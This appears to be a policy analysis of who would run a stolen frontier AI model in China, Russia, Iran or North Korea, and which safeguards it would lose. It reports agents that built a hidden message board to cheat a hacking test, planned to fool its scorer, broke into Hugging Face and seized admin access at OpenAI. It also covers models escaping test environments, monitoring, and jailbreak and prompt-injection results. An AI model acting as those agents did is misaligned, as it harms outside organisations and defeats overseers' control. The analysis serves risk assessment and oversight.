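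A country that sent a stolen model to a Chinese data center would be giving China the model, whatever the agreement said, because the host could copy the weights and the thief couldn't make sure it hadn't. Iran took a similar risk when it supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones and then helped Russia build a factory to make them. Russia went on to produce far more drones than Iran had delivered, with more and more of its own parts, and no longer depended on Iran for them.

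China might not want the stolen weights, because the United States would probably blame it for the theft if the developer traced the model to a Chinese data center. A cautious Chinese government could offer North Korea access to free Chinese models instead. If China did want the weights, it could insist on running the model itself, which would let Chinese officials read every question North Korea asked. Having China host the model therefore makes most sense for a thief that wants payment or goodwill more than secrecy.

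### What a stolen model adds to a free one

For many purposes, Russia, Iran and North Korea don't need to steal a model. American developers don't offer their models in these countries, but people there can get around the restrictions. Fortune (2025) reports that a suspected North Korean group used ChatGPT to draft a South Korean military identity card for a phishing attack. A better model wouldn't have helped much, since the card only had to look real. Free Chinese models can also write phishing emails, translate documents and fix code, and no developer can ban the people who run them.

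The difference is greater for breaking into well-defended systems. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The free model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

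An attacker could partly make up for this by trying more often. On those figures, Kimi K3 would need ten attempts on average for one success, and the best closed models would need one or two. Attempts are cheap, so a group that attacks hundreds of poorly protected companies for money, as North Korea's hackers do, might be satisfied with the free model. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that current models' attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect. A GRU unit trying to get into a particular power company or ministry might be discovered the first time it failed.

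More attempts also don't help when the free model can't do the task at all, as when Kimi K3 failed to take full control of browser software. Codebreaking may be similar, because the agency needs a mathematical idea that a weaker model might never produce. Russia probably has the most to gain from better codebreaking, since its services already collect large amounts of foreign communications.

However, using a free model doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Kimi K3 is so large that an agency that can run it on its own machines can probably run a stolen frontier model too. An agency without enough chips would do better to use either kind of public model through someone else's service than to steal weights it couldn't load. The best way to tell who in Tehran or Pyongyang could run a stolen model may therefore be to find out who already runs a large Chinese one.

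### How the three differ from China

The table gives estimates of which kind of organization would be running most copies of a frontier model six months after each country's hackers stole it. These are again based on judgment rather than data. The figures for China are the same as in the earlier estimate, with the institutes and the new central body combined.

| Main operator | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
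|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy service, military hackers or their contractor | 48% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Technology company working for the state | 33% | 20% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Institute, university or new central body | 19% | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Foreign host or buyer | Not estimated | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Russia is the most similar to China because two of its companies, Sber and Yandex, could run a model better than any Russian spy service. The Kremlin might involve one of these companies if it wanted to use the model across the army or the government. In Iran, the most likely alternative to the Guards or the ministry is a university, probably working under their supervision. North Korea has almost no organization besides the bureau to give the model to, so the main question is whether the bureau would keep it or sell it.

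The estimates for Iran and North Korea are especially uncertain because a single hidden shipment of a few hundred chips would greatly change what either could do. Such a shipment would probably not affect who controlled a stolen model. A Revolutionary Guards commander with 300 chips would still have more use for a hacking tool than for a research assistant, and even less reason to ask a university for help.

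## Which safety measures does a stolen model lose?

A stolen copy of an OpenAI or Anthropic model would at first refuse many of the same requests as the original, because the results of the developer's training are in the weights. Most other safety measures are separate programs, rules and people that would stay with the developer.

### Inside the weights and around them

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) sorts safeguards by how much control they require over the computers that run the model. Trained behavior, such as refusing requests and keeping to the assigned task, requires very little, so a stolen copy still has it. But anyone who holds the weights can train this behavior away. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that is much easier than removing the safeguards of a model whose developer keeps the weights.

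A new operator would have to replace the measures around the model itself.

| Measure | What it does | What a new operator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Block dangerous requests, and answers that got past the model's own refusals | A second model that recognizes what to block |
| Account checks | Limit who can use the model | A list of approved users |
| Monitoring of agents | Alerts staff when an agent does something it shouldn't | More chips, and people to answer the alerts |
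| Staged access | Lets a few users find problems before everyone else does | Time |
| Incident response | Stops an agent and limits the damage | Staff with the authority to halt work |
| Withdrawal | Takes a faulty model out of use | A record of every copy |

Freely downloadable models have the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which an AI safety organization wrote with Z.ai, points out that a company hosting a model can fix it for all its customers at once, while a downloaded copy stays the same unless its user installs the fix. A thief wouldn't be offered the fix. A host can also label text and images as AI-made, and an operator producing propaganda would prefer to lose those labels.

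Tse and colleagues also warn that even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safety training. A ministry that trained its copy on its own files might therefore damage habits it wanted to keep, and might not notice without the developer's tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

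On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string of characters. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be hacked in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software through the same internal server, and one agent found a way to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. However, they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for information about the program that would help them fool this check. On July 11, they got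 into Hugging Face's servers in an attack involving about 700 agents. The scoring program didn't make the check, so the break-in gained them nothing.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. OpenAI had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking, to measure how well the model could hack. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this.

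OpenAI later tested some of its other safeguards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment on how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system, which reads the notes a model writes as it reasons, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running on these tests, and OpenAI discovered the agents' activity only on July 19.

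OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that the safeguards it gives customers work, and it had improved its monitors with the incident in mind. METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, so no independent party has confirmed the hundredfold figure. Even if the true effect is much smaller, the same weights can evidently behave very differently depending on the systems around them.

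A thief could easily recover part of that difference by writing its own instructions, since they are only text. But it would need to know which instructions work, and OpenAI learned that by running tests designed around a failure it had already seen.

A stolen model used for hacking would work under conditions much like those in July. The message board had about as many agents as the thousand-agent hacking campaign estimated earlier, and a spy service would turn off the hacking filters too. Some targets would have no flaw the agents could find, which would make the task impossible. The agents might then attack an unrelated company, perhaps in a friendly country. They might also attack the spy service itself. By July 19, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

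### What the developer knows

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during one training run that contributed to the research model. It also found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI therefore knows that this model becomes dangerous when it is stuck. A thief with only the weights would have no training records to search and might learn this through a similar break-in.

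A thief could read the developer's published test results for a model on public sale, but an unreleased model might have none. Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so a new operator couldn't just run a standard test.

Records also help a developer find incidents it missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The outside partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January, came to light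 only in August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as bad. A spy unit that deleted its logs to keep the theft secret could not run such a search.

### Is today's low risk due to safeguards?

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their users didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that judgment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, and examples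 missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions.

If they are right, the main reason for the low risk would still hold after a theft, because a model's limited ability is a property of its weights and the stolen copy would have the same weights. Tse and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about free models, finding no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes a loss of control more likely. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion because it releases such models, and evidence has had little time to accumulate.

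This is consistent with OpenAI's hundredfold figure, because today's models can break into a company but probably can't cause a catastrophe. Missing safeguards would therefore mostly add incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though they could matter much more in a more capable model. The review also concerned what a model might do against its users' wishes, so it is no reassurance about a state that deliberately uses a model for attacks.

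### What each operator would rebuild

A thief has good reasons to rebuild the safety measures that protect it. It would want to know who was using the model, keep the weights from leaking and stop AI agents from damaging its network. It has much less reason to protect foreigners, and a hacking unit would see a filter against hacking as a fault.

An intelligence service or military cyber unit probably knows how to isolate machines and check its staff. Codebreakers could run the model on a network with no outside connection, as Los Alamos does with o3. Hackers' agents have to reach their targets, so hackers would need a guarded connection that let the agents attack one ministry and nothing else. OpenAI's agents got through roughly this kind of barrier.

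A secret unit also couldn't invite outsiders to check its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with all four companies taking part. A spy service could ask another department for a similar assessment, but it would have to reveal the theft. Warnings might also be poorly communicated within the unit. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand what the board meant. Such a failure seems more likely in a unit where each team knows only its own task than in a company whose staff can talk to one another.

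A hacking contractor would probably rebuild the fewest safety measures. It would have few staff to watch the agents and an incentive to tell customers that nothing had gone wrong.

An AI company could apply the filters and monitors from its own models to the stolen one. It might have safety staff who know what to look for, if the government allowed them to learn about the model. But it would probably also have more users to monitor. If the company wanted the stolen model for AI research, agents running on it would need access to code, chips and training runs. Anthropic gives its own models this kind of access. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers measures that include monitoring internal use, automatically blocking some actions and reviewing a model before it is used internally. A Chinese company in a hurry might copy only some of these measures.

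An institute would know its own subject but might not be able to contain an agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has far more experience of testing AI than a weapons laboratory would. When it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, it deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute has since changed that practice. A university laboratory would also have to guard against a second theft, since students and visiting researchers come and go and its network might be easier to enter than OpenAI's.

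### Does the operator's identity decide how safely the model runs?

The incidents of 2026 suggest that an operator's purpose affects how safely it runs a stolen model at least as much as whether the operator is a company or a spy agency.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful test because the same company ran the same model for different uses. OpenAI gave customers Sol with its hacking filters on, but its own evaluators ran it with the filters off. Some of the Sol agents in those evaluations joined the attack on Hugging Face.

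Hacking tests also allow a comparison between different organizations that use a model for the same purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic's outside partner and a British government institute all ran such tests without the usual safeguards, and in all three cases the agents affected outsiders. The organizations made rather similar mistakes, although one is a private developer, one a contractor and one a state institute. But these cases came to light because the organizations disclosed them, and none involves a spy service or a Chinese company.

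Haste is another explanation that applies to everyone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Benton was about to join METR, which checks these companies, but even Anthropic's defenders accept part of his argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it needed flexibility.

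A thief would be under even more time pressure. If a free model will match the stolen one in five months, a month of careful testing uses up a fifth of the lead. An officer who wanted to spend that month testing would have to justify it to superiors who knew the model was losing value.

Those superiors could also overrule whatever the operator would normally do. A leader who wanted results by a deadline could make a careful company careless, and one who feared an embarrassing accident could make a spy service test for weeks. There is no direct evidence about how a government would treat a stolen model, but the example of Beria's scientists suggests that people who fear punishment for failure may check their work very thoroughly, though they may also hide their mistakes.

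Fear of losing control could make any operator more careful. After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, as Cotra notes. OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights and told staff to pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A spy chief would also care about agents taking over his own servers, but he would have to find out first, and even OpenAI, with its experience in monitoring, took eight days to do so.

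Which organization runs the stolen model probably matters more after something goes wrong. OpenAI let outsiders study its failure, and Anthropic notified the organizations that Claude had affected. A spy service would have strong reasons to do neither, so its victims couldn't repair their systems and other operators couldn't learn from the mistake.

Knowing who runs a stolen model would also help show what it is used for. If the Ministry of State Security is running it, the model is probably for spying, and many of the safeguards would be missing because of that use. If DeepSeek were given the same job, the hacking filters would still be missing, but more experienced engineers might be monitoring the agents, provided the ministry let them see what the agents were doing.

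## Are China's AI companies more careful than its military and security services?

China's AI companies employ safety researchers and publish some of their findings, while the PLA and the MSS publish almost nothing about how they run AI. This difference doesn't establish that a stolen model would be safer with DeepSeek than with a spy service. Outside experts grade the companies poorly, and the tests required by Chinese law mostly cover a model's output to the public, so they wouldn't apply to a model that a company ran in secret.

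### The companies' grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of the companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts, one based in Beijing, then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows the results for the three Chinese companies and for Anthropic, which did best.

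| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

Poor grades are not peculiar to China. The French company Mistral finished below DeepSeek, and Elon Musk's xAI finished only slightly above it.

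The first row matters most for a stolen model. It covers whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and whether it lets outsiders test them before release. The experts found little or nothing to assess at any of the three Chinese companies. The companies may not run such tests, or they may keep the results private. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which, because it relies mainly on what companies disclose. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

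The experts did find some useful practices. They credited Z.ai with meaningful measures to respond to incidents and to limit the risks of models used inside the company, as a stolen model would be. Alibaba has safety staff in both its model team and its security team, and it disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The experts thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its agents acted without permission.

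However, none of the three had published a policy to protect whistleblowers. An engineer worried about a secret project would have even fewer people to tell. The index also leaves out how well each company protects model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. It therefore can't show whether Z.ai would be better than DeepSeek at preventing a second theft of a stolen model.

### What the companies promised

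In May 2024, Z.ai joined OpenAI, Google and other developers in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for safety, put teams in charge of managing risks, be more transparent and study the dangers of advanced AI. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who saw "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading Chinese and American developers.

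According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June 2026. Z.ai's was 16 months overdue, though the company helped write Tse and colleagues' framework for open models, which may partly make up for the delay. The December promises are harder to check, since a company can set up a safety team and test its models without publishing anything. One of the institute's experts dismissed the commitments such companies had signed as "generic".

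Chinese AI companies seem to have done more on safety since the index's cutoff. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organization, reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September. In October, it covered Moonshot's steps to curb hacking with Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on their tasks. DeepSeek's work is especially relevant because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test.

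Concordia AI also runs a risk monitor that tests Chinese and foreign models. In May, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A change of method may explain part of the increase, because Concordia launched a new version of the monitor in July.

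Two foreign governments have tested Chinese models too. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. Agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. The Commerce Department has an interest in discouraging the use of Chinese models, and DeepSeek has since released newer ones. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American models have done similar things.

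A stolen American model would already be trained to refuse some harmful requests, so DeepSeek's results mostly show how little priority the company gave to this kind of safety in 2025.

### What Chinese law makes them test

A company must pass a government security review and register its AI service before offering it to the Chinese public, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the tests in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

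The committee listed 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the government or divide the country, but also terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination (nine risks), the rights of individuals (seven), commercial wrongdoing (five), and inaccurate or unreliable answers (two).

The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of the sampled answers are acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 percent of them. To stop companies from making models that refuse everything, the committee requires another 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

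These tests have clear pass marks, and some of them protect users. But the 31 risks don't include the model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into a power company or escaping its operator's control. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to such dangers in the long term but set no test for them. A model could therefore pass by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, even if it was as good at hacking as Claude Mythos.

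China has tests for dangerous AI abilities, but they appear to be mostly voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that a state-affiliated institute invites companies to register for its assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control, but gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

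Official guidance has gone further than the law. In September 2024, a framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that a new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The third version, in September 2026, identifies loss of control as a core risk and focuses on agents and robots, but Martin points out that it is not law.

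The frameworks are also often vague about what a company should do. The 2025 version warned that criminals could train malicious models from open ones but, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), proposed only one countermeasure, which was to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

Guidelines for AI agents from May 2026 are more practical. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on future standards that proposes security tests for agents, limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If DeepSeek builds these controls for its own agents, it could use them on a stolen model too.

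For now, though, China places only "modest requirements on foundation models", according to Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the government to demand more testing of models' abilities before release. Both were writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Chinese AI policy.

### Why the rules wouldn't reach a secret model

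China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. They explicitly exclude companies, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The MSS therefore wouldn't need a special exemption to run a stolen model for its own analysts.

China's military has legal exemptions. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The commission may have written strict rules for AI on those networks, but it hasn't published any.

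Much of the legal difference between a company and a spy agency would disappear if the company worked in secret. If DeepSeek ran a stolen model only for the MSS, it would not be offering a public service, so it wouldn't have to register the model or pass the content tests. The MSS's secrecy rules could also prevent it from using the outside testers it might hire for an ordinary product.

### What the army has written about unreliable AI

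Chinese military experts have written openly about AI's weaknesses. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat, and they worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and the military's ability to test new systems. These were individual experts, and some may have wanted more funding to solve the problems they described. Still, people in and around the military clearly know that AI can fail.

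The army also has general rules for testing equipment. A regulation that took effect in February 2022 requires tests of whether new equipment performs as designed and works in realistic combat conditions, followed by checks once units are using it. It is unclear from public sources whether the regulation covers a language model that a cyber unit installs on a few servers. A secret unit could easily treat a stolen model as a software tool rather than new equipment.

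The army's requests for DeepSeek and other Chinese models show some of what its units want. Some require a model to run offline, presumably mainly for secrecy, though this would also help contain a misbehaving agent. The requests that list hacking abilities contain little detail on how a unit would stop an agent that went after the wrong target.

China officially holds that people should keep control of weapons, a position it set out in a 2021 paper for a United Nations arms control conference. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, a Chinese diplomat at the UN urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times.

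These positions leave many uses of AI unrestricted. In 2018, China proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons partly by the impossibility of stopping them once they had started, which would exclude any weapon with an off switch. The definition also wouldn't cover hacking agents, because it concerns weapons that kill. Concordia AI notes a similar gap in China's official white paper on arms control, which warns about AI and dangerous chemicals but doesn't address AI's use in cyberattacks.

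### What worries the MSS

The MSS warns the public about AI surprisingly often for a spy agency. In September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI security in the internet regulator's journal. He described AI as the main battlefield of global technological competition, according to Caixin (2026).

Chen listed six risks, according to a summary by the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026). The first was that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten China's political system. The others were more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign control of technology, disruption of social order, and changes in warfare. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of the new danger from hacking.

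Loss of control wasn't one of the six. Chen mentioned opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions, but as problems for society in general. He wrote that whoever used algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely in war would control the battlefield. That is an argument for using AI quickly, although he wasn't writing instructions for his own officers. Martin notes that Chen didn't address China's own use of AI in cyberattacks.

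In March 2026, the ministry also published a practical guide to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users call the lobster. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," warned that the agent could spread misinformation. A week earlier, China's national center for computer emergencies had warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and that the agent could misunderstand what its user wanted.

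An MSS hacking unit would face the same problems if it used its own AI agents. A foreign company that noticed the intrusion could plant instructions for the agents to find. The Chinese government evidently knows about this kind of attack, so the unit has no excuse for ignoring it.

Evidence of what the security services actually do comes mainly from leaks. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighboring countries, and perhaps for training AI to help. Rehearsal is a form of testing before use. Hackers who practiced on a copy of a network might notice an AI agent straying from its task, but they would mainly want to know whether the attack worked.

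### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* essay

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", according to the official English text (Xi, 2026). He also wanted China to keep refining its measures to "forestall loss of control".

In DigiChina's collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known reference to the danger of losing control of AI in particular. She warns that Chinese officials use "controllable" in several senses, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. She isn't sure that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a model might pursue its own aims.

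Qing Yuan (2026) expressed that worry in a November essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also warns that military command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict.

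Neither Xi's speech nor the essay sets out rules for the PLA or the MSS. Xi didn't mention the armed forces or the intelligence services. The essay treats military AI as an international problem and suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, cited the revised Cybersecurity Law, rules on generative AI and ethical standards as examples of how China was acting on Xi's principles.

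Still, the speech could affect how a stolen model was run. Chinese officials study such speeches for guidance, and an officer who wanted another month for testing could now quote Xi in support. But another officer who wanted to move faster could reply that the model was already under human control because a person had approved the operation.

### Comparing the same safeguards

| Safeguard | AI companies | PLA | MSS |
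|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required content tests for public services, mostly voluntary tests of dangerous abilities | General rules for new equipment, unclear for language models | Nothing public |
| Monitoring | Guidelines for agents, some internal measures at Z.ai | Nothing public about monitoring agents | Nothing public |
| Access control | Varies, and many companies publish their own weights | Isolated networks and security clearances | Probably strict on paper |
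| Outside review | Government reviews, voluntary assessments, foreign tests of released models | No known independent review | No known independent review |
| Incident reporting | Serious cyber incidents to the authorities, little to the public | Presumably up the chain of command | Presumably up the chain of command |

The companies' models clearly get more outside review. Once anyone can download Kimi K3, Moonshot can't stop foreign researchers from testing it, and their findings give the company a reason to fix problems. But a company would have to keep a stolen model secret, so it would lose this advantage too.

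China's security services have a mixed record on access control, the area where a spy agency or an army should do best. The MSS's contractor i-Soon lost its internal files in a leak, and a hacker who worked with an MSS branch allegedly gave malware to a friend. In 2022, an anonymous seller offered what he claimed were Shanghai police records on a billion people, after someone had left the database open to the internet. But companies make the same kind of mistake. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It contained users' chats and secret keys, and DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch.

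The companies seem closer to the military and security services on incident reporting than the table suggests. Chinese companies have to report serious cyber incidents to the government within hours, but the government doesn't have to tell the public or foreign victims. If a stolen model attacked a foreign hospital by mistake, neither DeepSeek nor the MSS would be likely to tell the hospital.

### Who has the better reasons to be careful?

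China's AI companies may be more careful because their staff have more experience with how agents fail. DeepSeek's engineers see agents misbehave every day, and some of them work on preventing it. An MSS officer might never have seen an agent cheat on a task and might believe it when it reports success. A company also has competitors, customers and foreign researchers who point out its failures.

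The case for the army being more careful is that it has stronger reasons to want a predictable system. A company can apologize if its chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer, but a hacking agent that shuts down the wrong country's power grid could draw China into a crisis it didn't intend. Armies also have long experience managing dangerous equipment through clear orders, restricted areas and officers who are personally responsible for accidents.

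But wanting reliable weapons doesn't guarantee getting them. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported an American intelligence assessment that corruption in China's missile force had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Outside experts couldn't confirm this, and some doubted it. That June, the Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defense minister who had earlier run the army's equipment department, for corruption, including bribe-taking. If officers can hide faults in a missile, they can also hide them in an AI agent, which fewer of their superiors would understand.

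The case for the Ministry of State Security (MSS) being careful is weaker than for the companies or the army. It lacks the companies' experience with AI and, apparently, the army's formal system for testing equipment. Its strongest reason for caution is that an AI agent that attacks the wrong target could expose the theft. That would encourage the MSS to keep its agents covert and on target, but also to hide any accidents.

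An AI company would probably run a stolen model somewhat more safely than the MSS if both used it for the same purpose and the company's safety staff could work on it. The army is harder to compare with a company. It might well run the model more safely for codebreaking on a closed network, where isolation matters most. Experience with agents matters more for hacking, because the agents have to reach the outside world, and the companies have more of that experience.

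### How much does silence show?

Not publishing safety results is much stronger evidence of carelessness for a company than for a spy agency. Suppose an observer initially thinks an organization is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careless one never publishes safety results. If a careful company has an 80 percent chance of publishing, its silence should lower the observer's estimate that it is careful from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If a careful spy agency has only a 2 percent chance of publishing, its silence should lower the estimate to just 49.5 percent.

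These figures are invented, and 80 percent may be too high for a Chinese company, which can satisfy its regulator in private. At 40 percent, the lack of a published safety framework would lower the estimate only to about 38 percent. But DeepSeek publishes a great deal about how its models work and how cheaply it runs them, so the fact that it hasn't published a framework counts against it.

The MSS's silence is almost no evidence of how careful it is. American and British intelligence agencies also keep most details of their hacking tools secret, and that alone doesn't suggest they don't test them. Chen's article is only slightly more informative, because a minister writing for the public would leave out his agency's methods however good they were.

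Unplanned disclosures would be better evidence. A leaked MSS contract requiring a way to stop an agent mid-attack would suggest real care, as would a PLA tender for software to monitor agents. Repeated attacks on targets of no use to China would suggest carelessness, though investigators would first have to rule out criminals and contractors working for themselves.
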